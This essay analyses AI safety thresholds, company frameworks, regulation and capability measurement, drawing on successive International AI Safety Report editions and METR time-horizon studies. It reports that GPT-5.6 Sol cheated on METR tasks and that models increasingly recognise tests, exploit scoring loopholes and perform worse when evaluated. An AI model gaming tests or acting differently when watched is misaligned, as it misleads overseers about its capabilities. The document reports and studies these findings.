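On the planning trial alone, Opus 4 was on the safe side of the lower threshold. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule the danger out, and the arithmetic supports that. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 plans would have given an uplift of almost 2.9 times, and Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points on each average. The upper threshold of 5× was less useful because no model could have reached it. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. An alternative threshold,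 a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means a difference in scores.

Anthropic did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, or how an advantage in a written exercise carries over to a real attempt. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, raise the same question about the tests behind this decision.

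After releasing its previous model, Anthropic had already largely decided to give its next, most advanced model stronger protections, whether or not it had established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready before the rule required these protections, and to start finding their faults. The Opus 4 results then gave it another reason to use them.

In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and in August it did the same for GPT-5. Each time, the company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its threshold for "High". One employee, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought releasing ChatGPT agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The safeguards included refusals of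 suspicious requests and a system that flags some of them for expert review.

The third developer was Google, whose *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* is dated 1 August 2025. The Decoder reported, citing the card, that the model may have reached an alert threshold for helping people with few resources develop CBRN weapons.

The published evidence behind the three similar announcements differed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compared seven companies that July, only Anthropic had reported a controlled trial with people. A company can therefore say "cannot rule out" after a trial with a close result or without having run a trial.

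### Is "cannot rule out" a usable threshold?

The phrase does have a practical advantage. A trial with ten people in each group can rarely prove that a model is dangerous or that it's safe. A company that must act only on proof of danger therefore benefits from weak tests, while one that must act unless it can rule the danger out loses money on them and has a reason to run better ones. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, commends OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as "High" without definitive evidence and recommends the approach to other developers.

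Requiring safeguards when danger can't be ruled out works best if the safeguards impose little burden and are easy to withdraw. Anthropic expected its filters to add moderate computing costs and block some legitimate requests, but it could switch them off again. Under the model described earlier, acting is the better choice in such a case. Being unable to rule out danger would be a poor reason to halt development altogether, since nobody can rule out every danger from a capable AI model.

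The phrase also leaves open how much doubt is enough. Sonnet 4 fell in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's scheme calls for more evaluation. The company still released it under ordinary protections, because the model's results in the planning trial and in conversations with expert testers were clearly weaker than those of Opus 4. That decision was probably reasonable, but no one could have predicted it from the written threshold alone. The rule would be clearer if the company stated beforehand how confident it had to be, for example 95% confident that uplift is below 2.8×.

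As models improve, it gets harder to rule out that they have crossed a capability threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This is a sensible response to an unreliable threshold, because the company does part of the work that crossing it would require without first having to settle whether the model has crossed it.

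### What twelve company frameworks contain

Companies set out their threshold rules in documents that the Report calls Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish one. In November 2025, Bengio counted at least 12 companies with a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. That was more than twice as many as at the start of the year. The Report's 2026 edition gives the same number, but for companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

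Most of the frameworks cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own. They usually describe how the company will test its models, which capabilities trigger extra measures, how it will protect the models from theft and what it can do in response. The responses vary widely, as these examples from the 2026 edition show.

| Company | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Critical": could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | Halt development until safeguards meet the standard for this tier |
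| Meta | "Critical" risk | Stop development |
| Amazon | Capabilities that could cause significant public harm if misused | No public release without appropriate safeguards |
| Microsoft | "High" or "Critical" risk | Further review and safeguards |
| Nvidia | Highest of five risk scores | Detailed assessment, which an independent committee must approve |
| xAI | Scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities | Heightened safeguards for high-risk scenarios |

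Meta would stop developing a model in its top risk tier, while Nvidia would send a model in its top tier to a committee. The companies also define their tiers differently, so the same model might not reach the top tier at both.

Few frameworks connect a capability to an amount of harm. Thresholds remain largely qualitative or capability-based, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), whereas aviation and nuclear regulators use explicit numbers. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company 16% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because it doesn't explicitly tie its capability thresholds to that definition. OpenAI specifies what it will do at "High", but not how likely a disaster has to be before it considers the risk unacceptable.

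There is little evidence on whether the frameworks reduce risk. Most are recent, companies disclose little about how they apply them, and no standard external audit exists. Bengio cites one study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies kept them unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarks for AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. Protection against theft is one of the main measures a threshold rule is supposed to trigger.

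The rest of the Second Key Update gives some idea of how well the safeguards work. Attackers who use specially written inputs to trick a model succeed less often than they used to, but with ten attempts they still get through about half the time. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a model similar to one company's may be available without its safeguards in less than a year. Some developers try to make open models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse this. Leaving the dangerous material out of the training data seems to have a more lasting effect.

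### The first legal duties

Some of these promises are now law. The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, helps developers comply. For the most advanced models, it covers evaluations, risk assessment, security and serious incident reporting. South Korea has passed a law with requirements for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors.

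California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. A similar Illinois law starts at the same time, and from 2028 Illinois will also require annual independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July 2026 as a first for a US state.

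SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, so developers still choose their own thresholds. Publishing them lets outsiders notice when a company changes its rule or appears to break it. Incident reports can help with the review step by showing that a safeguard has failed, if companies recognise and report the failure. Bengio and colleagues thought it too early to assess the effect of these laws. California's law had been in force for about a month when the 2026 edition appeared, and the audits that might show the effect are more than a year away.

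### Policy that produces evidence

A threshold rule has no effect if nobody collects the evidence that would trigger it. In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani called for strong evidence before highly committal policy. In July 2025, he and nineteen co-authors argued in the journal *Science* that policymakers shouldn't remain idle while evidence is thin, because policy can help produce it faster. Unlike the 2024 article, this one listed several authors' ties to companies.

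They propose that governments give developers incentives to test models before release and to work with trusted outside testers. The testers should disclose who paid them, how much time and access they had, and whether they were free to publish bad results. Large companies should also tell the public more about their safety practices. After release, governments should monitor harms, which requires rules on who must report an incident, what counts as one and whom to inform. Researchers who test models in good faith also need legal protection, because testing for misuse often means bypassing a model's safeguards, which the usual terms of service forbid.

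Bommasani and his co-authors want this research to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Anthropic used a control group for this purpose. They also recommend strengthening defences that would be useful even if the AI risk turns out to be a false alarm, for example by focusing on the suppliers of materials needed to make a biological weapon.

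They note that if-then rules are common in fiscal, climate and disaster policy, and that these rules let people work together on a response even if they disagree about when evidence will appear. Their proposal is similar to what Casper and colleagues want, despite the dispute over the 2024 article. Both groups favour disclosure and incident reporting now. Neither group's list of measures specifies how much evidence should trigger a burdensome restriction.

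### Thresholds set by the companies they bind

At present, developers mostly choose the scenarios, run the tests, set the thresholds and decide whether their safeguards are sufficient for themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. In the post *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic of OpenAI's safety claims calls the company's security standard vague and says that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

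Developers have the best access to their models, and a government that wrote the thresholds would depend on them for much of the data. This is a good reason to let companies propose thresholds, but a weaker reason to let them judge their own compliance. Anthropic took a small step towards separating these two roles in April 2026, when its policy began allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission, to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

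A company can also change a rule shortly before the rule would bind it. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet. The only insiders the old standard did not require protection against were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Such people are very hard to protect against, so the change may have been justified, but the timing is what critics of self-set rules would predict. Critics could point to the change only because Anthropic publishes a log of its changes.

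Some revisions extend the rules rather than weaken them. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) records three versions of that company's framework in sixteen months, and the current one also covers harmful manipulation. Rules for a technology that changes this fast have to change too, but outsiders have difficulty keeping up. The 2026 edition describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that version with a complete rewrite three weeks after the edition appeared, and had amended the policy three more times by the end of May.

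Competition makes relaxing a rule more tempting, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised document on its testing, and that OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research tool weeks late. This doesn't show that either company skipped the tests, but outsiders need these documents to find out whether they did.

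*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes this as a coordination problem, since one company's protections achieve less if its competitors don't adopt comparable ones. Outsiders often can't compare or audit the thresholds, so a company can release a model quickly and still claim commitments similar to everyone else's. The paper proposes common thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. These would make it harder for a company to gain an advantage by quietly lowering its own thresholds, though an independent party would still have to check the test results.

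## The capability trends the Report tracks and how they are measured

The Report takes almost all of its numbers from research groups, companies and official statistics. Two research organisations, Epoch AI and METR, supply most of the figures on AI progress. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power, data and money go into AI models. METR times people on a set of tasks and checks whether AI agents can complete the same ones. The measures in the 2025 edition, the First Key Update and the 2026 edition fall into eight families.

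| Family | Typical unit | Who collects the data | Does it recur across the three issues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yearly growth in computing power, data and efficiency | Mostly Epoch AI | In both full editions |
| Test scores | Percentage of questions or tasks solved | Test designers, AI developers, Epoch AI | Yes, but the choice of tests changes |
| Task length | Minutes or hours of skilled human work | METR | From the First Key Update on |
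| Adoption | Share of people, workers or firms that use AI | Survey researchers, Stack Overflow, Microsoft | Yes, with changing groups and definitions |
| Misuse | Documented cases, scores on tests of dangerous skills | AI companies, police and security agencies, researchers | Yes, mostly as separate cases and studies |
| Incidents | Reported events in which AI did harm | Incident databases, news media | Cases in every issue, no common count |
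| Employment | Jobs and wages in occupations exposed to AI | Economists | Yes, from different studies |
| Safeguards | Companies with safety frameworks, share of attacks that get through | AI companies, outside testers | In both full editions, and briefly in the First Key Update |

Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho was also in the writing group for both full editions of the Report. The writers therefore know the input figures well, but few outsiders produce estimates that could be used to check them.

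The last four families have the least settled units of measurement. For example, Bengio writes in the foreword to the UK government's Second Key Update that the effectiveness of safeguards varies over time and between applications. A single percentage would not show that variation. Inputs, test scores, task length and adoption are easier to track from one issue to the next, though each can be misleading.

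### Compute, efficiency and data

Training compute is the number of calculations that chips perform to train a model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that it grows about five times a year for the models that use the most compute. They cite Epoch AI's trend data and a 2024 Epoch analysis, whose title gives a range of four to five. In the 2025 edition, Bengio gave a rate of four times a year, but for notable models since 2010, a broader group than the few largest. The higher number therefore doesn't necessarily mean that growth sped up. For the broader group, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives almost the same rate, 4.1 times a year.

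Better chips explain only a small part of the growth in computing power. According to Bengio, the computing power that a dollar buys grows about 1.35 times a year, so a developer that wants five times as much as the year before has to spend about 3.7 times as much. This is close to a separate estimate in the 2026 edition that the cost of developing leading models has grown 3.5 times a year since 2020. The largest training runs already use about $500 million worth of computing, and the trend will last only as long as investors keep paying for it.

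Electricity is another possible limit. The 2025 edition projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 1 to 5 gigawatts of power, and the 2026 edition raised that to 4 to 16 gigawatts. Both conclude that energy will probably not stop the growth before the end of the decade. But the 2026 edition bases that conclusion on American power projects that could support runs of around 10 gigawatts, which is well below the top of its projected range.

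Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance because of better methods. The 2026 edition puts the reduction at a factor of two to six a year, based on a 2024 study by Ho and others. The study's central estimate is three, the same figure as in the 2025 edition, so the range reflects a fuller account of the uncertainty rather than a change in AI.

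Projections depend heavily on where in this range efficiency gains fall. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency twofold, effective compute grows tenfold a year. With sixfold efficiency gains, it grows thirtyfold. After four years, the total increase is 10,000-fold in the first case and 810,000-fold in the second. Bengio and colleagues seem to have overlooked this compounding when they write that, at the upper end of the range, developers could match a given capability with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. Gains of two to three times a year would already do that in four years (16-fold and 81-fold), while sixfold gains would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1,300.

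Both editions put the growth of training datasets at about 2.5 times a year, based on a study that Epoch researchers first posted in 2022. This trend is the closest to reaching a limit. The public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and developers already train on datasets approaching that size. At this rate, they would need ten times as much data within two and a half years. They can turn to images and video, or to synthetic data, which AI models generate. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. If nobody can check it, errors can build up from one generation of models to the next.

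Inputs are also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it does better on a range of tests. The 2025 edition cites a review of 16 techniques that developers apply after the initial training. The techniques generally used less than 1% of the original compute and improved a model about as much as five times more training would have. Training compute also leaves out the gains from letting a model use more compute when it answers.

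### Three figures for 2030

The 2026 edition contains three different figures for how much training compute could grow by 2030. Each can be reproduced from a growth rate and a number of years.

| Growth by 2030 | Starting point | Calculation that reproduces it |
|---|---|---|
| 125-fold | Not stated | Three years at 5 times a year (5³ = 125) |
| About 3,000-fold | "Today", so about 2025 | Five years at 5 times a year (5⁵ = 3,125) |
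| 10,000-fold | GPT-4, the leading model of 2023 | Seven years at about 3.7 times a year |

The 3,000-fold figure is the easiest to explain, since it applies the growth rate the edition gives to the five years from 2025 to 2030. The 125-fold figure, in the summary box of the same section, fits a count that starts around the end of 2026. That is a strange starting point for a document with evidence up to December 2025, so the figure may be a mistake.

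The 10,000-fold figure was already in the 2025 edition, which used growth of four times a year. The 2026 edition kept the figure but raised the rate to five times a year. Seven years at that rate would give about 78,000-fold growth since GPT-4.

The newer growth rate weakens the edition's reassurance about chip supply. Bengio and colleagues write that chip production could support 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, well above the 10,000 times that the trend requires. At the newer rate, the trend requires 78,000 times, leaving little margin.

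Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives another figure, 1,000 times the compute of today's largest models, which is what five years of fourfold annual growth would produce. A reader who wants one range can use 1,000 to 3,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. The low end assumes that compute grows fourfold each year, and the high end assumes fivefold.

### Test scores from issue to issue

Most of the Report's evidence on capabilities consists of scores on benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that testers give to many models.

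| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, word problems up to competition level | About 5% (2021) | 94.8% (2024) |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science questions | 33% (June 2023) | Over 80% (2025) |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | About 40% (late 2024) | Over 60% (2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions in over 100 fields | Under 5% (early 2024 models) | About 26% (August 2025) |

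Scores like these rise fast, but combining scores from different issues into one trend is risky. In the 2025 edition, the top score on a high-quality subset of SWE-bench rose from 22% in April 2024 to 45% in August. In the UK government's First Key Update, the best models in late 2024 solved only 40% of what is apparently the same set of problems. Models had not got worse, but the First Key Update takes its series from Epoch AI, and scores on such tests depend partly on the software each tester builds around the model.

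The tests can contain mistakes. The First Key Update cites an analysis which found that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are probably wrong. If so, a model with a perfect score in those subjects would have answered many questions incorrectly.

A percentage also has meaning only within its own test. If a score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 40% to 60%, a company still learns little about how much work it could hand over to an AI agent. Researchers at METR therefore proposed using working time, a unit that people already understand.

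### How METR measures task length

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is what "task length" means here. The method has six steps.

1. The researchers assembled 170 software and research tasks, from ones that take seconds to ones that take many hours. They drew on two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and wrote 66 short tasks of their own.
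2. They paid people with relevant expertise to do the tasks, with a bonus for speed or success. A person failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running past eight hours, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*.
3. They defined the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful people's times. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long.
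4. They gave the same tasks to twelve models released between 2019 and 2025, with no time limit.
5. For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length.
6. They read off the lengths at which the curve passes through 50% and 80%.

The curve in step 5 has a simple form. If P is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, then

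ln(P / (1 − P)) = b × log₂(h / t).

The number b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so P is 50%. For P to be 80%, the left side must be about 1.39, so t must equal h halved 1.39/b times.

The 2026 edition reports that the best 2025 models succeed about 50% of the time on tasks of about 2.5 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes. That is a factor of five, or 2.3 halvings, which makes b about 0.6. The same curve would give 99% success only on tasks of about 45 seconds. This last figure extrapolates too far to be reliable, but it shows why a manager can't leave a "2.5-hour" model unsupervised for 2.5 hours.

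The edition's figure for four-hour tasks does not fit the curve. Bengio and colleagues write that models with a 50% success rate on 2.5-hour tasks fall below 25% on four-hour tasks. A curve through their 50% and 80% points would give about 40% at four hours and would reach 25% only at about nine hours. Either the four-hour figure comes from different data, or success on long tasks drops faster than the smooth curve implies.

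*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes the gap between the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time. A half-life would mean that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task. With a half-life of 2.5 hours, an agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to 48 minutes, but the 2026 edition reports only 20 to 30 minutes. Agents fail more often on short tasks than they would at a constant failure rate, probably because tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI model.

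The people in step 2 matter as much as the models. *BRIDGE* (2026) points out that these people knew the field but had never seen the particular project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who has worked on the project for years might finish a "two-hour" task much faster. The researchers also drop the times of everyone who failed, including those who ran out of time, which probably makes the recorded length of hard tasks too short.

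METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, so a two-hour task length does not cover every kind of two-hour work. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting levels, and it expects task lengths to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### From half an hour to several days

Kwa and colleagues found that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 2026 edition uses this rate to project that AI agents will complete tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, at 80% success. The calculation multiplies the starting length by two for every doubling period that passes. Starting from 30 minutes in late 2025, it gives these results:

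| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.6 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 4 months | 4 hours | 32 hours |

Both paths start from the same point, but by late 2027 the first reaches most of a working day and the second reaches four working days, about six times as long.

Evidence for the faster rate was already available when the 2026 edition appeared. Kwa and colleagues had written that the trend might have accelerated since 2024. In the First Key Update, the 50% task length rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year, doubling about every 4.4 months. A few days before the edition came out, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used an updated set of tasks and estimated the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that release, describes the current pace as tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before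 2024. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when developers will already be using a sizeable share of their compute for reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for correct answers.

The 80% series did offer some support for a seven-month doubling time. According to the 2026 edition, it rose from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year, which means it doubled every seven and a half months or faster. But a reader of that edition would not learn that the seven-month rate was already in doubt.

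The newest published readings are for 50% success:

| Model | Release | 50% task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| Best model in the 2026 edition | 2025 | About 2.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours, depending on scoring |

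If the 80% length is still about a fifth of the 50% length, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 2.4 hours at 80% success in February 2026. The seven-month path would not reach that length until spring 2027. The ratio may have changed, but only a large change would bring this estimate down to the slower path.

The last row of the table is unreliable because METR found in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives three results: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 if the testers leave those attempts out, and more than 270 if it counts as success. METR considers none of them robust. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts METR's fitted results for 26 models, the latest from April 2026.

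METR also has few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. The current set has 228 tasks, but only five take 16 hours or longer. With so few, one extra success or failure can move a reading by hours. For the longest tasks, METR also has to estimate the human time more often than it can measure it.

A doubling of the time horizon may also reflect a larger gain in capability at some points on the scale than at others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, but that difficulty climbs steadily beyond 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30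 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

This matters for the Report's projection because the projection starts at exactly 30 minutes. In the previous year, models progressed from under 10 minutes to 30, a range where making a task longer makes it only slightly harder for them. On that evidence alone, growth should have slowed afterwards. The 2026 measurements showed that growth sped up instead, so models must have improved even faster than the doubling times suggest.

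### How many people use AI

The Report's adoption figures come from surveys and company data, and they usually measure different things. The 2026 edition reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The share of American workers who use general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% in mid-2025. Over half the working-age population uses AI in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, compared with probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Microsoft produced the country estimates largely from data on Windows computers, adjusting for countries where fewer people own them. Microsoft sells AI products, but it has no obvious reason to understate their use in poor countries.

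The same edition reports that AI use in the United States ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. The 46% figure for all workers can't be an average of these sector figures, because it is higher than all of them. The sector figures probably count firms that use AI in their business, while the 46% figure counts workers who use it at all.

Software developers are the only group that all three issues cover in some way. The 2025 edition by Bengio cites a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 63% of professional developers used AI tools in 2024, up from 44% a year earlier. The First Key Update gives 51% for 2025, but this counts only daily users, so it does not show a decline. About 19% of respondents in 2025 said they did not use AI tools, so the figure comparable to 63% is about 81%. The Report had the data for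 a consistent series for 2023 to 2025 but did not print it.

Despite high use, 47% of developers in the 2025 survey somewhat or highly mistrusted AI tools. Usage also doesn't measure how much the tools help, which has varied between studies. In large workplace experiments, developers with AI code-completion tools finished 26% more tasks. In a smaller study, 16 experienced developers working on large projects they knew well took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR's low-context timings would not reveal that problem, because the people timed were not familiar with the projects.

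### Why tests and real use come apart

Bengio and colleagues make the "evaluation gap" between AI systems' performance in tests and in real use a central theme of the 2026 edition. Several problems contribute to this gap, and they don't all bias test results in the same direction.

The most familiar problem is contamination, when a model has seen the test questions during training. Researchers looked for it in SWE-bench Verified by measuring how much of the models' output matched the original text word for word. They found up to 35% overlap, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests. Some memorised text is harmless, but the difference suggests that part of the score reflects recall. Another study found that rewording the questions could lower scores on reasoning tests by as much as 65%. Most developers neither track contamination nor disclose it, so outsiders usually can't correct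 a score for it.

A test also becomes less useful once most leading models score close to the maximum, because it can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers call such a test saturated. MATH went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in three years. A saturated test understates progress because scores level off even if models keep improving. METR's shortage of long tasks has a similar effect, but it shows up as a wide margin of error rather than a flat line.

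A third problem is that test tasks are tidier than real work. A computer could score every task in the original METR study. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* notes that reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models, also works best on such tasks. The 2026 edition adds that real projects involve incomplete information, limited resources and coordination with others, which the tasks lack. In one METR study, an agent wrote working code, but people still had to put considerable effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

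In 2025, the best models solved over 60% of SWE-bench Verified, but scores on more realistic tests were much lower. The best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, under 40% in a customer service simulation, and 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but these results show how much scores from the same year can differ between tests.

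Real users also expose faults that tests miss. When researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warmer, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a company that relied on those scores would have had no reason to withhold the warmer models.

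Finally, the 2026 edition reports that models distinguish tests from real use, and find loopholes in the scoring, more often than they did a year earlier. Exploiting a loophole inflates the score, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counts as success. Recognising a test can also lower the score, because in some experiments models performed worse under evaluation than in other settings. Most of this evidence comes from laboratory studies, and the First Key Update is cautious about how far it applies to ordinary use.

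For policymakers, the direction of a test's error matters more than its size. A test that overstates how well an agent does office work may lead a company to waste money on it, while a test that understates a dangerous skill may lead the developer to release the model without the safeguards it needs. There is good evidence that tests overstate practical usefulness, but it doesn't show that they overstate dangerous skills too. Testers may get less out of a model than a determined user will, because results depend heavily on the instructions and tools the model receives.

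### Proposed remedies

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to use new or secret questions. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test designed to minimise contamination, the top reasoning model in the First Key Update solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without outside tools. But secret questions make it harder for outsiders to find wrong answers like those in Humanity's Last Exam. Developers could also report how much of a test appears in their training data, so that the questions can stay public and readers can discount the score.

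Testers can counter saturation by writing harder and longer tasks, as METR is doing, but longer tasks cost more to time. Timing three people on a 40-hour task means paying for 120 hours of skilled work to get a single data point. *BRIDGE* suggests a cheaper method that estimates how long a task would take people from how well AI models do on it, after calibrating the estimates against known human times. This could extend the scale to many more tests, but the estimated task lengths would then depend on the performance of the models they are used to measure. If a new kind of model does well on some long tasks, the method could record those tasks as short and miss part of the improvement.

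Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots next to each task length, so that readers can see whether the time a task takes humans still predicts its difficulty for AI. This would take little work, since METR already has the data. Their own curve also predicts held-out results better than the standard one. Using that curve would not help with cheating or the shortage of long tasks.

Researchers have started to test systems on professional assignments and real remote jobs so that the tests are more like work. The 2026 edition describes an emerging "evaluation science" that aims for measurements that predict what happens outside the laboratory. It also mentions field tests, in which researchers observe a system in the setting where people will use it. Field tests take longer than benchmarks and are harder to repeat on the next model, so they are better for occasionally checking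 the faster measures than for monthly tracking.

To detect when a model has recognised a test, researchers are trying to examine its internal workings or monitor the reasoning it writes before answering. Both methods may work, but the written reasoning does not always match how the model reached its answer. Monitoring after release avoids the problem because the model is then in real use, but companies own the usage records and independent researchers have only limited access to them.

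## How the Report tells early signals from observed harms

An AI system can score high on a test of a dangerous skill without causing much harm in practice. Persuasion, one of the risks in the 2026 edition, is an example. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, people who discussed trivia questions with an AI system changed their beliefs about the answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for people who discussed them with another person. Malicious groups have tried to use AI to change political opinions, but AI companies that investigated such campaigns found little evidence that people widely shared the material. AI-generated posts make up only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media.

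The difference may exist because getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, and because people who hear several competing views may be harder to persuade. The experiment was sound, but it measured only whether AI can persuade someone who is already paying attention.

### From a test score to a harm that AI caused

The 2026 edition doesn't arrange its evidence as a chain, but most of it fits one with five links.

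| Link | What the evidence has to show | Main sources in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can do a relevant task in a test | Benchmarks, competitions, laboratory experiments |
| Uplift | A person does better with the model than with other tools | Controlled trials, often on harmless stand-in tasks |
| Recorded use | Someone has used AI for the harmful purpose | Threat reports from AI and security companies, journalism |
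| Harm | Someone has suffered damage | Incident databases, surveys, employment data |
| Harm that AI caused | The damage would have been smaller without AI | Comparisons between groups, expert judgement |

Each link can fail separately. A capable model may offer no uplift because a search engine already provides the same help. A person who gains uplift may not want to hurt anyone. An attack that uses AI may fail, and one that succeeds might have succeeded without AI.

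Researchers use modelling and theory to reason about links that nobody has observed. Some simulations suggest that the cost of distribution will limit AI persuasion, and much of the concern about loss of control rests on theoretical arguments about how training can go wrong. Bengio and colleagues accept all these kinds of evidence and set no rule about which kind can support which link. A reader therefore has to check which link a given finding supports.

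The evidence may not arrive in the order shown in the table. For example, a journalist can document a fraud committed with a cloned voice before anyone has measured how much the cloned voice helped.

### Four cyber threats, with AI's part listed separately

The clearest attempt to keep the links apart is a table of cyber threats in the 2026 edition. For each threat, Bengio and colleagues list the trend between 2024 and 2025, the evidence that attackers use AI or could benefit from it, and the contribution that AI may have made to the trend. In short form, it looks like this:

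| Threat | Trend | Evidence about AI | AI's contribution to the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | Confirmed use in real operations | Very likely |
| Influence operations | Sustained high level | Confirmed use in real operations | Likely |
| Theft of data and passwords | Increase | Signs that AI can meaningfully help attackers | Limited, probably secondary |
| Development of attacks | Increase | Signs that AI can meaningfully help attackers | Some, probably secondary |

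The original heading for the evidence about AI, "Confirmed AI capabilities", is a little misleading because most of the entries describe recorded uses, such as criminals caught with a particular tool, and none is a test score.

Phishing means tricking people into revealing passwords or other sensitive data. The trend in that row is based on one report that identity-based attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025 and another that phishing and similar deception increased sharply in 2024. Other sources report that attackers increasingly adopted generative AI during 2024 and that fraudsters use deepfake tools to get past identity checks. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI "very likely" contributed to the trend, because AI is clearly capable of the task and several sources describe multiple attackers using it.

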